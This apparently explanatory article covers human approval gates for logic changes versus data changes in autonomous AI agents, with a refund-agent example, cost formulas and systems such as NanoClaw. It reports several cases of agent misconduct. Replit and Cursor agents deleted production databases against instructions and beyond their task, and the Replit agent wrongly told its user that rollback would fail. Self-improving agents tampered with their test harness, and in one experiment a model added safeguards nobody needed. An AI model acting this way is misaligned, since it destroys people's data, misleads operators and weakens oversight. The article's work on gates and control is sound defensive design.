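# Human approval for logic changes but not data changes in autonomous AI agents

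## What counts as a logic change and what as a data change?

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and chooses again. Many agents write notes for later use and update records, and some rewrite their own instructions or build new tools. Whoever runs such an agent has to decide which of these changes it may make alone. Commonly, the agent may change facts and records freely but needs a person's approval to change the code, rules or tools that determine how it decides. The usual reason is that people can find and correct a wrong value, while wrong logic affects every later decision.

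An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order and the customer's record, applies the shop's refund rule and, if the claim passes, issues the payment. The rule allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery, and staff handle later claims. The agent also keeps notes for itself, for example that one courier tends to mark parcels as delivered a day early.

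Suppose the agent makes two edits. It corrects the delivery date in one order from 3 March to 5 March, and it changes the period in the refund rule from 30 days to 60. Each edit replaces one number with another, but the new date affects a single customer's claim, while the new refund period affects every claim from then on.

The corrected date is a data change, which is a lasting change to the facts or records that an agent reads or keeps that leaves its decision procedure as it was. The longer refund period is a logic change, which is a lasting change to how the agent decides or acts, for example to its code, decision rules or tools. If only logic changes need human approval, the agent corrects the date at once. The new refund period goes to an approval gate, where a proposed change has no effect until an authorised person accepts it.

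Whether a change counts as a logic change or a data change depends on how the changed item is used, because a computer holds programs and data in the same memory, as the same kind of binary numbers. A pattern of bits acts as an instruction when the processor fetches it to carry it out, and as data when another instruction reads or overwrites it. For example, the file that contains the refund agent's program is data to the text editor that opens it and the backup software that copies it, and a program only to the interpreter that runs it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that change themselves, traces the idea that programs and data can share one form to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 used a code of whole numbers to represent both. It also describes EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that kept its problem-solving heuristics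 as objects it could edit and test. To classify a change, one has to know which program or model reads the altered item, and whether it follows that item or only looks it up.

The word "lasting" in both definitions also matters, because much of what an agent holds disappears when its session ends. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, starts each session with a fresh context window, the text that the model can read at one time. It carries over two kinds of text, instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself. A half-finished plan for one refund lasts only as long as the session, so it is neither a data change nor a logic change. NanoClaw, software that runs agents inside containers (sealed-off computing environments), has different approval rules for temporary and lasting changes. Its agent may install a software package in the current session's workspace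 without asking anyone, but it must ask an administrator to make the package available in every later session.

### The parts of an agent

Ren and colleagues describe an agent built on a language model as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where t marks the moment in time. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Σ stands for everything around the model, which the survey calls the scaffold, and it breaks down further:

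Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ)

Here p is the prompts and standing instructions, m is the memory and the methods for saving and retrieving it, T is the tools, and g is the remaining control logic, such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints. The survey sorts research on self-improving agents by which of these parts the agent changes. Some methods retrain the weights on examples the agent has produced. Others edit prompts, reorganise memory, or create and refine tools, and some redesign the whole scaffold. Agents now change every part on the list, at least in research systems.

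A slightly finer list is more useful for a working agent. The table applies this list to the refund agent. All eight parts persist after a session ends.

| Part | In the refund agent | Place under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The language model, which the shop rents from an AI company | Logic |
| Harness code | The software around the model that builds its context, runs its tools and stores its state | Logic |
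| Tools | Functions that look up an order, issue a payment or send an email | Logic |
| Instructions | Standing text that the model reads in every session, including the refund rule in words | Logic by the definition; disputed in practice |
| Configuration | Settings that the harness reads while running, such as a ceiling of $200 per payment | Disputed |
| Skills | A stored procedure for damaged parcels, in text or code, which the agent loads when it needs it | Disputed |
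| Memory | The agent's own notes, such as the one about the courier | Usually data; disputed |
| Business records | Orders, customer details, past refunds | Data |

Configuration is hard to classify because it is stored like data but works like logic. The $200 ceiling is a number in a settings file, and raising it changes no code, yet it determines which payments go out. It also constrains the agent more reliably than the refund rule does, because the software enforces settings whatever the model decides. Anthropic warns that Claude Code treats instruction files and saved notes as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model usually follows them but nothing forces it to. In the shop, a model that misread the refund rule could approve a claim on day 40, but a harness that checks the ceiling would still stop a $250 payment.

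Ren and colleagues define a skill as a reusable update to the agent's own configuration. It has no fixed place there, since it can be a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or even changed weights. They classify skills by what each one acts on when the agent uses it. The procedure for damaged parcels acts on the task, while a skill that rewrites the agent's prompts or installs a new tool acts on the agent, so using it is itself the kind of change the rule covers.

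The survey's notation includes memory in the scaffold, Σ. The weights and scaffold together determine the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each possible action in a given situation. A saved note can therefore change the policy just as a new tool can, and the notation doesn't distinguish data from logic within the scaffold. It has no symbol for orders and customer records, which belong to the world the agent acts on.

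Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, draw the line in a different place. They divide the agent's state into model parameters, text resources, tools, and the architecture that connects the parts. Text resources cover system prompts, memory, worked examples and written procedures. Changing them alters "what the agent knows", while changing tools alters what it "can do". The distinction depends on form, with text that the model reads on one side and executable code on the other. A written recipe for handling damaged parcels is therefore a text resource, but the same steps as an executable workflow are part of the architecture. The refund rule also counts as something the agent knows if it is written as a sentence in the instructions. Under the definitions above, however, it is logic wherever it appears, because it determines how the agent decides.

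### A practice with several versions

The rule is an engineering practice with no single founding text. Several developers have adopted their own versions of it, and they draw the line between logic changes and data changes in somewhat different places.

NanoClaw makes one of the clearest distinctions between the two. The agent may edit its memory and standing instructions without approval. It can extend itself only by requesting software packages or connections to new tools, and an administrator must approve each request by pressing a button. The agent can read the source code that runs it but cannot change it. The developers give security as their reason, because a request for more capabilities is what an agent would send if an attacker had planted instructions in its input.

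Other developers require approval for changes to an agent's standing rules. elvex, whose customers build agents on its platform, offers an optional feature that lets an agent propose changes to its own rules after feedback in a conversation. The agent must always ask before making them. If the refund agent's 30-day rule were in its standing instructions, the agent could rewrite it unaided under NanoClaw's arrangement but would need permission under elvex's. YeckehZaare, in *Self-Modifying Agent Graphs Need a Governed Meta-Layer*, argues more generally that a system alters its own "executable design" when it changes its prompts, tools, policies or the layout of its components, and that such changes need approval as well as isolated testing, versioning and rollback (restoring an earlier stored state).

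Anthropic and OpenAI have built something similar into their coding agents, mainly by guarding particular files. Anthropic applies special rules when Claude Code tries to write to protected paths, which hold version-control data and the agent's own configuration. The notes the agent saves for itself are in one of the protected folders, but Anthropic exempts them in ordinary sessions. This is close to the plain form of the rule, except that in some modes a second model reviews the protected writes instead of a person. OpenAI lets its coding agent Codex write in its working folder by default but keeps certain paths inside it read-only, including `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.agents`.

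*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent with much more freedom. It may rewrite its code, prompts and identity profile, but its written constitution forbids it from bypassing reviewed change control, and the human operator can still shut it down or roll it back. Some designs do not follow the split between logic and data. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* creates skills by itself and improves them as it uses them. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, provides for a person to approve each write to memory. Terminology also varies. Lin and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if it decides when and what to change without a person's approval at each step. An agent that needs approval for logic changes but not data changes could meet that definition for its data but not for its logic.

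### Changing itself and changing an outside system

So far the refund agent has mostly changed its own parts, but it also changes things that belong to the shop. When it corrects a customer's address or marks an order as refunded, it makes a data change in the shop's database. If the shop also lets it maintain the website, it might edit the code that calculates prices at checkout. That is a logic change to the shop's system, since it changes how the shop calculates prices but not how the agent decides refunds. People apply the same rule to changes inside and outside the agent, replacing "the agent" with "the system" in the definitions when the change is outside it.

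Coding agents show why the two situations need separate treatment. Their job is to write other people's logic, and requiring approval for every change to project code would stop the work at each step. Anthropic therefore lets Claude Code edit files inside the project folder in its auto mode. For users who prefer to review changes afterwards, it suggests another mode that accepts edits automatically. The protected paths still apply. As a result, an agent may rewrite thousands of lines of a customer's program with less supervision than it would need to change one line of its own settings. Whether that is sensible depends especially on whether someone reviews the program before it runs for real users.

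The boundary between the agent and its surroundings can also move, so classifying an edit requires knowing whether any agent will run on the result, as well as whether an agent is editing itself. Claude Code can load a folder of add-on code at the start of a session and reruns that code whenever a file in the folder changes. Anthropic protects the folder because an edit that looks like ordinary project work would change the agent. NanoClaw sends changes to its agents' source code through a separate builder agent. The builder treats that code as an outside project, but its edits change the logic of the agent that later runs on the code.

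Issuing a refund fits neither class neatly. It adds an entry to the shop's records, which is a data change, but it also moves money, and it alters no rule or tool. Developers usually govern such actions with separate controls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models, describes systems that ask a person to confirm each potentially consequential action before they take it. It treats the degree of autonomy as a setting in that software, which operators can adjust for each task and tool. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that build and run scientific computations on shared clusters, where users have approval controls over actions that change the state of the system. The shop could similarly let the agent correct delivery dates without approval, hold any change to the refund rule for a manager, and require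 a signature on every payment above $200.

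## Why would reversibility justify free data changes and gated logic changes?

A shop that lets its refund agent correct delivery dates alone, but makes a new refund rule wait for a manager, expects a wrong date to be cheaper to undo than a wrong rule. The argument for this arrangement has four premises:

1. Errors in data are local, visible and correctable. A wrong delivery date affects one order, the customer will probably complain, and a clerk can type in the right date.
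2. Errors in logic spread, hide and compound. A wrong refund period affects every later claim, each payment looks normal by itself, and the losses grow daily.
3. A logic change can also disable the means of noticing or undoing it, for example by switching off an alert or a log.
4. Review is costly, because it takes up a person's time and delays good changes along with bad ones. It therefore belongs where undoing is hardest.

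If all four hold, the agent should change data freely and wait for approval before it changes logic.

The premises about data errors and logic errors are tendencies with exceptions. A coding mistake that blocks every refund brings complaints within the hour, and a wrong address can go unnoticed for years if the customer never orders again. Logic errors are hardest to notice when each result looks plausible. If the refund period changes from 30 days to 60, every payment still goes to a real customer with a real order. Only someone who compares the dates with the shop's policy or watches the monthly total would notice.

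A logic change can disable a check, which may cause no loss by itself but lets later mistakes last longer. Suppose the harness emails the manager whenever a day's refunds exceed $3,000, and the agent removes that email while tidying the code. Nobody would then hear of later refund mistakes. The agent could also delete the log of which rule applied to which claim, or alter the approval gate so that later changes skip it. A wrong delivery date can't do any of this. Ouroboros's ban on bypassing reviewed change control guards against such changes.

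### Irreversible decisions in economics and business

Economists studying the loss of natural land developed the general principle that delaying an irreversible decision has a value of its own if the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) set out this idea, as did separate work by the French economist Claude Henry that year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines that value as the gain in expected benefits from waiting.

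The chapter uses the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. The income from farming is known, but the value of the standing forest is uncertain. An owner who waits to learn that value can then either clear the forest for 140 or keep it, which yields 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it proves to be worth little. The owner can therefore get 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. An owner who commits at once to keeping the forest forever risks getting only 60, and one who clears it at once gives up the chance of 320.

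Waiting has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and delay brings new information. An approval gate delays a change so that a reviewer can try to find out whether it is sound. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, so a gate gains nothing if the reviewer cannot tell a good change from a bad one. Delay can also do irreversible harm. The chapter's example is climate policy, where postponing emission controls avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming continue. In the shop, a faulty refund rule loses money every hour that its correction waits for approval.

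Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, described a similar idea in his letter to shareholders for 2015. In the passage reprinted in NOBL's *How Jeff Bezos Frames Decisions for Speed and Inventiveness*, he calls irreversible or nearly irreversible decisions "one-way doors", which need slow, careful deliberation. He considers most decisions "two-way doors", which people can go back through if they dislike the result. Bezos worried mainly about excess caution. In lines quoted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*, he warns that large organisations tend to use the heavy process for reversible decisions too, which makes them slow and less inventive. Requiring a manager's approval for every corrected address would be this kind of mistake.

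In his letter for 2024, Bezos's successor at Amazon, Andy Jassy, describes a two-way door as a decision that people can reverse with few or no ramifications. By that standard, changing the refund rule is not a two-way door. Changing 60 back to 30 takes a minute, but the shop will already have paid the extra claims.

The principle that the economists and Bezos share supports extra care with whatever is hard to undo, but it doesn't distinguish code from records. Using it to justify a gate on logic changes also requires accepting that logic errors are usually harder to undo than data errors.

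### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when review pays. Let p be the chance that a proposed change is wrong. If a wrong change takes effect, it costs L × T + R + I, where L is the loss per unit of time, T the time to detection, R the repair cost and I any further loss that nobody can recover. Let q be the catch rate, the share of bad changes that the reviewer stops. A gate pays when

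q × p × (L × T + R + I) > cost of review and delay

The left side is the average loss that the gate prevents per change. The right side applies to every change, good or bad. It covers the reviewer's time and whatever the shop loses when a good change waits for review or is wrongly rejected.

As an invented example, suppose the refund agent also maintains the shop's price list and sets one product's price too low. The shop loses $4 a day until a clerk notices after 30 days, so L × T is $120. Correcting the record takes $10 of staff time and there is no further loss, so the error costs $130 in total. If 2% of such changes are wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, the gate saves 0.5 × 0.02 × $130, or $1.30 per change on average. A review costs $8, so the shop should let the agent make these changes without one.

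Now suppose the agent wrongly changes the refund period to 60 days. The shop pays out an extra $500 a day for 14 days, or $7,000 in total. Staff time to restore the rule and check claims costs $1,000, and honouring written promises to customers who have not yet claimed costs another $2,000. With the same p and q, the gate saves 0.5 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $100. The review is therefore worth having even at $60, a higher cost that reflects the time a manager needs to think through the rule's consequences.

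Out of 100 price corrections, two are wrong and the reviewer stops one of them, so the shop spends $800 on reviews to avoid a $130 loss. For 100 rule changes, it spends $6,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss.

So far the formula supports the usual rule, but a data change can produce the same figures as the refund rule. Suppose the agent loads a supplier's new price list for 2,000 products, without changing any code, rule or tool. The supplier has started to quote prices per item instead of per box, so the shop sells whole boxes at the price of a single item. It loses $1,000 a day until staff notice the mistake in the weekly sales report. Restoring the prices and sorting out orders costs $1,000 in staff time, and annoyed customers take $2,000 of business elsewhere.

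| | One wrong price | Wrong refund rule | Wrong bulk price update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Data | Logic | Data |
| Loss before detection (L × T) | $4 × 30 days = $120 | $500 × 14 days = $7,000 | $1,000 × 7 days = $7,000 |
| Repair (R) | $10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Unrecoverable loss (I) | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Average saving from a gate | $1.30 | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of review and delay | $8 | $60 | $60 |

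The formula doesn't depend on whether a change is to data or logic. A gate that holds only logic changes would let the bulk update through, although reviewing it is worth as much as reviewing the refund rule. It would also hold some logic changes that are barely worth reviewing. If the agent proposes a friendlier greeting for its emails, and a bad greeting would cost the shop $200 in total, review saves $2 on average.

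A defender of the rule can reply that nobody knows L and T before a change takes effect, whereas software can often detect immediately which file an agent wants to edit. Whether the change is to data or logic is then an easily checked guide to the likely damage, and it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Its usefulness depends on how often data changes cause large losses and on whether the agent's changes fall clearly into one class or the other.

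The result for the refund rule also depends on the other figures. If the manager catches a quarter of bad changes instead of half, the gate saves $50, less than its $60 cost. The gate also stops being worthwhile if an alert exposes the wrong rule after two days, because L × T falls to $1,000 and the saving to $40. But if an earlier edit has removed the alert and the error lasts 60 days, L × T rises to $30,000 and the gate saves $330. The formula includes that increase in the cost of the wrong refund rule, so someone who judged the earlier edit by its own direct losses would call it harmless. The premise about disabled checks therefore needs separate attention.

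Averages can also mislead when one loss would be ruinous. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that studies data systems for agents, argues that the benefits of automation build up over time, while its harms are abrupt and currently "effectively unbounded". Suppose a change has one chance in 10,000 of causing a $1 million loss, and a reviewer would catch the problem half the time. The formula values the gate at $50, less than the $60 that a review costs. A shop that could not survive the loss might sensibly pay the $60 anyway. DAPLab concludes that agents need an environment that guarantees limits on the damage, because making disasters rarer will not be enough to make people trust them.

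### When data is harder to restore than code

In database engineering, data changes can be riskier than logic changes because they can be harder to undo. Programmers normally keep code in version control software such as Git, which stores each saved version of a file, so they can restore yesterday's program with one command. Many databases hold only the current values, so when an agent overwrites a delivery date, the old date is lost unless someone has set up a history or a backup. *The Write Side of the Agent*, a guide on tianpan.co, treats a file write as recoverable if the system takes snapshots, and a permanent deletion from a database without a backup as effectively irreversible.

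Data errors may also spread. The database blog flashdba's *The Brake Was Human. Now It’s Gone* argues that companies used to catch many bad records because people took days or weeks to read a report, discuss it and act, which left time to notice an odd number. When agents both read and write the records, the next agent treats one agent's mistake as fact and adds to the error with its own output. In the shop, the refund agent might wrongly record that a customer has returned a lamp. A stock agent would then count the lamp as available and a sales agent would sell it, leaving three records wrong without any change to the code. The post gives no measurements to support its argument. It also does not recommend a gate on every write, which would only return the process to human speed.

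Agents that have deleted databases are the clearest evidence against the premise that people can correct data errors. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building and running software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems, and against explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

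The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back, according to his post, which the news site LatestLY reproduced. Replit's documentation said that rollbacks covered database changes, The Stack reported. The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin might have given up on the data if he had trusted the agent. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback systems and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune. A few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to a user who was trying it out, according to software engineer Jack Vanlightly.

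A more disruptive case followed at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates it to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, recounts that he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

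To do so, the agent used an access token from a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also gave permission to delete storage. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume. Crane restored a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars they had booked, and the offices had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

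Railway later recovered the database, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) put the disruption at 30 hours. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. But PocketOS could not have counted on them. Eleven days before the deletion, a Railway employee had told another customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the same command deletes a volume immediately and permanently.

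At PocketOS, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so detection was fast (a short T in the formula) and the damage came from R and I. A gate on logic changes would not have stopped this deletion or the one at Replit, because neither agent had to change its code, rules or tools. Both agents already had instructions that should have prevented the deletions, but nothing enforced them.

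Railway's main remedy was to make such deletions reversible. Its dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, and the company has now extended this to its programming interface, which the agent used. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Deleting a volume is still a data change, but a mistaken deletion now does far less harm. Crane had asked for more, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations and backups stored away from the original data.

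### Rollback and compensation

Rollback works on whatever the system stores, but some effects of a change lie outside the system. These need compensation, a new action that offsets the effect. If a shop charges a customer twice, restoring last night's database removes the record of the second charge but doesn't return the money, so the shop has to send a refund.

Database researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A database normally groups related steps into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Long transactions delay shorter ones by locking parts of the database. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each small transaction takes effect when it finishes, and other work can run in between. If the saga stops halfway, the system cannot simply restore the earlier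 state, because other users may have acted on the results. Instead, it runs compensating transactions to amend what the saga has done so far.

The refund agent can follow the same pattern. Suppose it marks an order as refunded, pays the customer $80, sends a confirmation email and then tries to put the returned item back into stock, but the warehouse reports that the item never arrived. To compensate, the shop works backwards, sending a correcting email, asking for the $80 back and marking the order as not refunded. The shop fully controls only the change to its own record. The customer may refuse to return the money, and the second email doesn't remove the first from the customer's inbox. According to tianpan.co, a sender may be able to recall an email within seconds or minutes, but not after delivery.

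Rollback alone can make matters worse. If the shop restores its database to the state before the refund, the order appears unpaid again, and the agent may pay the $80 a second time. PocketOS had a similar mismatch when it restored its three-month-old backup. Its newest customers no longer existed in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane, writing before Railway recovered the data, expected the clean-up to take weeks.

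Restoring an old copy also discards every good change made since. For PocketOS, that meant three months of reservations. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, warned that a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more correct records are lost in the restore. A rule kept in its own file is easier to restore because the shop can do so without touching any orders. To make data equally easy to restore, tianpan.co suggests a write journal, in which the system records the previous value and the agent's reasons before each change. Staff could then reverse one bad entry and leave the rest alone.

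For any wrong change, then, it matters both whether the shop can restore the earlier state and what effects remain after it does.

| Wrong change | Class | Restoring the earlier state | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delivery date | Data | Re-enter the old date, if a record of it exists | Perhaps one wrong refund |
| Refund period | Logic | Restore the old rule | Every refund paid under the wrong rule |
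| Bulk price update | Data | Reload the old price list, if the shop kept it | Orders placed at the wrong prices |
| Deletion of the order database | Data | Restore a backup, if one exists | Missing orders from the time since the backup |

For the refund rule, the reversibility argument is strongest when applied to the payments, since the shop can restore the rule's text in a minute. To compensate for those payments, staff need to know which claims the agent decided under the wrong rule. They can search for these claims if the harness records the rule's version with each decision. Otherwise they have to check every refund by hand, which is even harder if the agent has also removed the log.

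## How does an approval gate for logic changes work?

An approval gate can spare the shop the search for wrongly decided claims by stopping a bad refund rule before it takes effect. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of software-writing agents that learn from their own work, describe four decisions that such a gate involves and that products often run together:

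- Proposal: which part of the agent's experience should lead to a change.
- Validation: whether the evidence for the change goes beyond the case that prompted it.
- Authorisation: who may change an agent that other people also use.
- Scoping: which users, projects or running copies of the agent receive the change.

The survey writes the whole process as a rule for updating the agent:

zₜ₊₁ = Apply(zₜ, ûₜ) if Gate(ûₜ; vₜ, pₜ, ρₜ) = 1

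zₜ₊₁ = zₜ otherwise

Here z is the agent's stored state and û is the proposed change. The gate's output depends on the validation results (v), the origin of the change and the authority behind it (p), and how widely the change may apply (ρ). The gate can consist of automatic checks, a person's approval, company policy or a mixture of these. The agent stays unchanged unless the gate returns 1.

### One change from proposal to rollback

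Suppose the refund agent can only pay claims that arrive within 30 days, and it notices that staff granted nine claims last month that arrived on day 31. It concludes that the refund period is too short and proposes extending it to 60 days. The agent can read the rule file but cannot write to it, so it sends the gate a request with the new text and the reason for the change.

Agents can draw the wrong lesson from experience at this stage. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment called Phantom Guardrails, in which a model proposed changes to an agent's harness. In 15 of 60 runs, the model received harmless input that resembled a familiar rule and added a safeguard against a violation that had never happened. It never did this when the input didn't resemble a familiar rule.

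The gate first runs automatic checks, which take little compute and spare the manager from reading broken proposals. One check confirms that the rule file still loads and that the change touches no other file. Another applies the new rule to sample claims with known answers, such as a claim on day 20 that the agent should pay. A third replays the past 90 days of claims under both versions of the rule and shows that the shop would have paid $45,000 more under the 60-day rule, or $500 a day. The checks can't determine whether the shop is willing to pay that much more, so the request then goes to the manager.

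The reviewer sees a diff, the exact difference between the present version and the proposed one, along with the reason and the test result:

```
- Refund in full if the claim arrives within 30 days of delivery.
+ Refund in full if the claim arrives within 60 days of delivery.
```

Reason: staff granted 9 claims on day 31 last month.
Replay of past 90 days: $45,000 more in refunds.
```

The reviewer needs to see the diff because the agent wrote both the change and the reason given for it. A summary such as "allows slightly late claims" could describe a 31-day rule or a 60-day one, and only the diff shows the actual limit.

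The shop's settings name the operations manager as the approver for refund rules, with the owner as her deputy. A clerk can read the request but cannot accept it. The manager looks up the nine claims and finds that the same courier delivered all nine parcels. That courier tends to mark parcels as delivered a day early, so these customers had claimed on time. The evidence supports allowing one extra day for that courier's parcels, but not refunds on day 45. She rejects the request and explains why.

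The agent then submits a second version, which allows 31 days for that courier's parcels and keeps 30 days for all others. In the replay, the agent would have paid 27 more claims by itself over the 90 days, all of which staff had granted. The manager approves this version.

A deployment program now installs the rule through an account that the agent cannot use. It stores the approved text as version 2, keeps version 1 and restarts the agent. If the agent installed the change itself, the shop would have to trust it to install exactly what the manager had accepted.

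Zhou and colleagues argue that acceptance of a change should stay provisional, so that operators can revise, quarantine or retire it as evidence comes in. They also want monitoring to link each later failure to the version in use at the time. In the shop, a weekly report counts the refunds paid under the new clause, and there are usually about two. In the sixth week there are 15, because the shop has started using another courier with a similar name and the rule matches both. The manager tells the deployment program to restore version 1 while the agent prepares a correction.

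A rollback has to undo anything the system derived from the change, as well as the visible text. If the agent rewrote the shop's online returns page to match version 2, that page must be reverted too. Restoring an earlier version usually needs no second review because someone has already approved it, and *Ouroboros* exempts such recoveries. The shop should still control who can start a rollback, because an old version may contain a fault that a later one fixed.

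### Properties that a gate needs

The gate can stop the 60-day rule only if the agent can't bypass it. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS showed that instructing the agent to ask first is not enough, so something outside the model has to block the change. NanoClaw's *Agent MCP tools* describes one way to do this. When the agent calls a tool to change itself, the tool only writes a request to a database. A program on the host, the computer that runs the agent's container, reads the request, checks that the agent has permission, and then carries it out. The developers treat the container as untrusted, so it "never gates itself".

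The proposer and the approver also need separate identities. The refund agent's account should be able to create requests but not accept them, and the gate should check the role of whoever responds. According to OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-56402*, NanoClaw lacked this check before version 2.1.17, so someone without an administrator's role could approve privileged actions. Separate identities also establish who is responsible. Cohen (2026), in *NanoClaw V2*, writes that every sensitive action needs a human name on it, and that the person who approves is accountable. In a very small shop, the owner may ask the agent for a change and then approve it. The agent still can't act alone, but nobody else reviews the owner's idea.

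Approval must apply to the exact version that the reviewer saw. Otherwise the agent could show the manager a 31-day rule and replace it with a 60-day rule after she accepts. Developers prevent this with a hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if any character changes. The deployment program recomputes the hash before it applies the change and stops if the result differs from the approved version's hash.

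Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* extends the idea to everything on the operator's screen. Bernstein sends agents' proposed tool calls to a human operator and computes one hash over the action, the agent's stated reason, the estimated impact, the procedure for undoing it and the deadline. The operator's decision must carry the same hash, and Bernstein refuses the decision if any of these details have changed. For some actions, such as deleting database records, the card also carries an "irreversible" marker, which nobody can remove without changing the hash. Bernstein keeps the cards and decisions in a log, so investigators can check what it showed the operator, but the log cannot establish that the agent's reason was true or that the operator read it.

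The gate should reject a change if nobody responds. If silence counted as consent, an agent could get the 60-day rule through by proposing it on a Friday night. When a request to use a stored password or key needs approval, NanoClaw sends an administrator a card and denies the request if nobody responds before the card expires. Bernstein also rejects decisions that arrive after the deadline, even if the chat program still shows the button. Deadlines are useful for rule changes too, because the replay behind a proposal goes out of date. Corrections also wait for approval, so the shop needs a deputy approver and a way to roll back changes without a new proposal.

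Finally, the agent must not be able to change the gate's own settings, such as the list of approvers, the list of protected files, the sample claims and the alert thresholds. If the refund agent could add itself to the approvers or mark the refund rule as an ordinary record, it could change the rule without human approval. Zhou and colleagues say that the components that generate and judge an update should not be able to quietly weaken the checks on it. They cite an audit of self-improving agents that found tampering with the harness in several systems. Some of the tampering survived in the ancestry of the agent that scored best, which suggests that selecting by test score can reward an agent for changing the test. NanoClaw stores one of its own settings, the list of extra folders that an agent may open, outside the project, where no container can reach it.

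### NanoClaw

NanoClaw's developers assume that prompt injection (planting instructions in text the agent reads) will eventually succeed, so they try to limit what an agent under an attacker's control can do. Cohen, who announced the second version, argues that judging commands one at a time doesn't work. Deleting a folder looks dangerous, but it is only tidying up if the agent just created the folder. NanoClaw instead gives the agent freedom inside its container and places controls at the container's boundary.

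NanoClaw's *Agent self-modification* sorts the agent's possible changes to itself as follows:

| What the agent wants to change | Approval | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, standing instructions and workspace files | None | The change lasts from the moment the agent saves it |
| Software packages | An administrator | The host adds the packages, rebuilds the container's template and restarts the container |
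| Tool servers | An administrator | The host adds the server and restarts the container |
| Source code, the combined instruction file and the container's settings | Not possible directly | The agent can read these files but cannot write to them |

A tool server is a program that provides the agent with extra tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The read-only files are inside or alongside a folder the agent can otherwise write to. NanoClaw attaches them separately as read-only, so the operating system rejects any attempt to edit them.

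Suppose the refund agent runs on NanoClaw and needs software that can read photographs of courier receipts. It submits a request, which can list up to 20 packages and include a reason. NanoClaw checks the package names inside the container and again on the host, because the host will insert them into a command. It then looks for an approver, first among the administrators of that agent's group, then the general administrators, then the owners. The first person it can reach by direct message gets the approval card, preferably on the chat service where the request arose. If it can't reach anyone, the request fails immediately and NanoClaw sends the agent an explanation.

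The card names the agent, the packages and the agent's reason. Its buttons are Approve, Reject, and Reject with reason. If the administrator approves, the host installs the packages and restarts the container, and a message prompts the agent to verify them and report back. If the administrator selects Reject with reason, NanoClaw asks for a one-line note and passes it on. If it receives no note within about five minutes, it sends a plain rejection.

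The five-minute limit applies only to the note. NanoClaw's description of package and tool requests includes no expiry for an unanswered card, but nothing changes until someone taps Approve. The command `ncl approvals list` shows pending requests. This kind of self-modification requires an optional module, and without it the host discards the agent's requests.

The card is less exact than a diff. The agent may ask for packages only by name, without a version number, so the administrator approves a name and the rebuild determines which version is installed. The owner of a remote tool server can also change its tools after an administrator has approved its address. NanoClaw's gate controls which packages and servers the agent may use, but it does not fix their contents the way a hash fixes the text of the refund rule.

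An operator can undo an approved change with a few commands. `ncl groups config get` lists the packages and tool servers the agent has gained. To remove a package, the operator runs `ncl groups config remove-package` and restarts the group with `--rebuild`. Removing a tool server takes `ncl groups config remove-mcp-server` and an ordinary restart.

Edits to memory and standing instructions need no approval and leave no approval trail. Both are stored as plain files in a folder without version history, so an operator has to read the files to check them. To reverse a bad edit, the operator must rewrite the file or find a backup. NanoClaw therefore keeps a better record of the changes operators have already examined than of those nobody has seen. For example, a refund rule in the standing instructions could change from 30 days to 60 without an approval card, a diff or a log entry.

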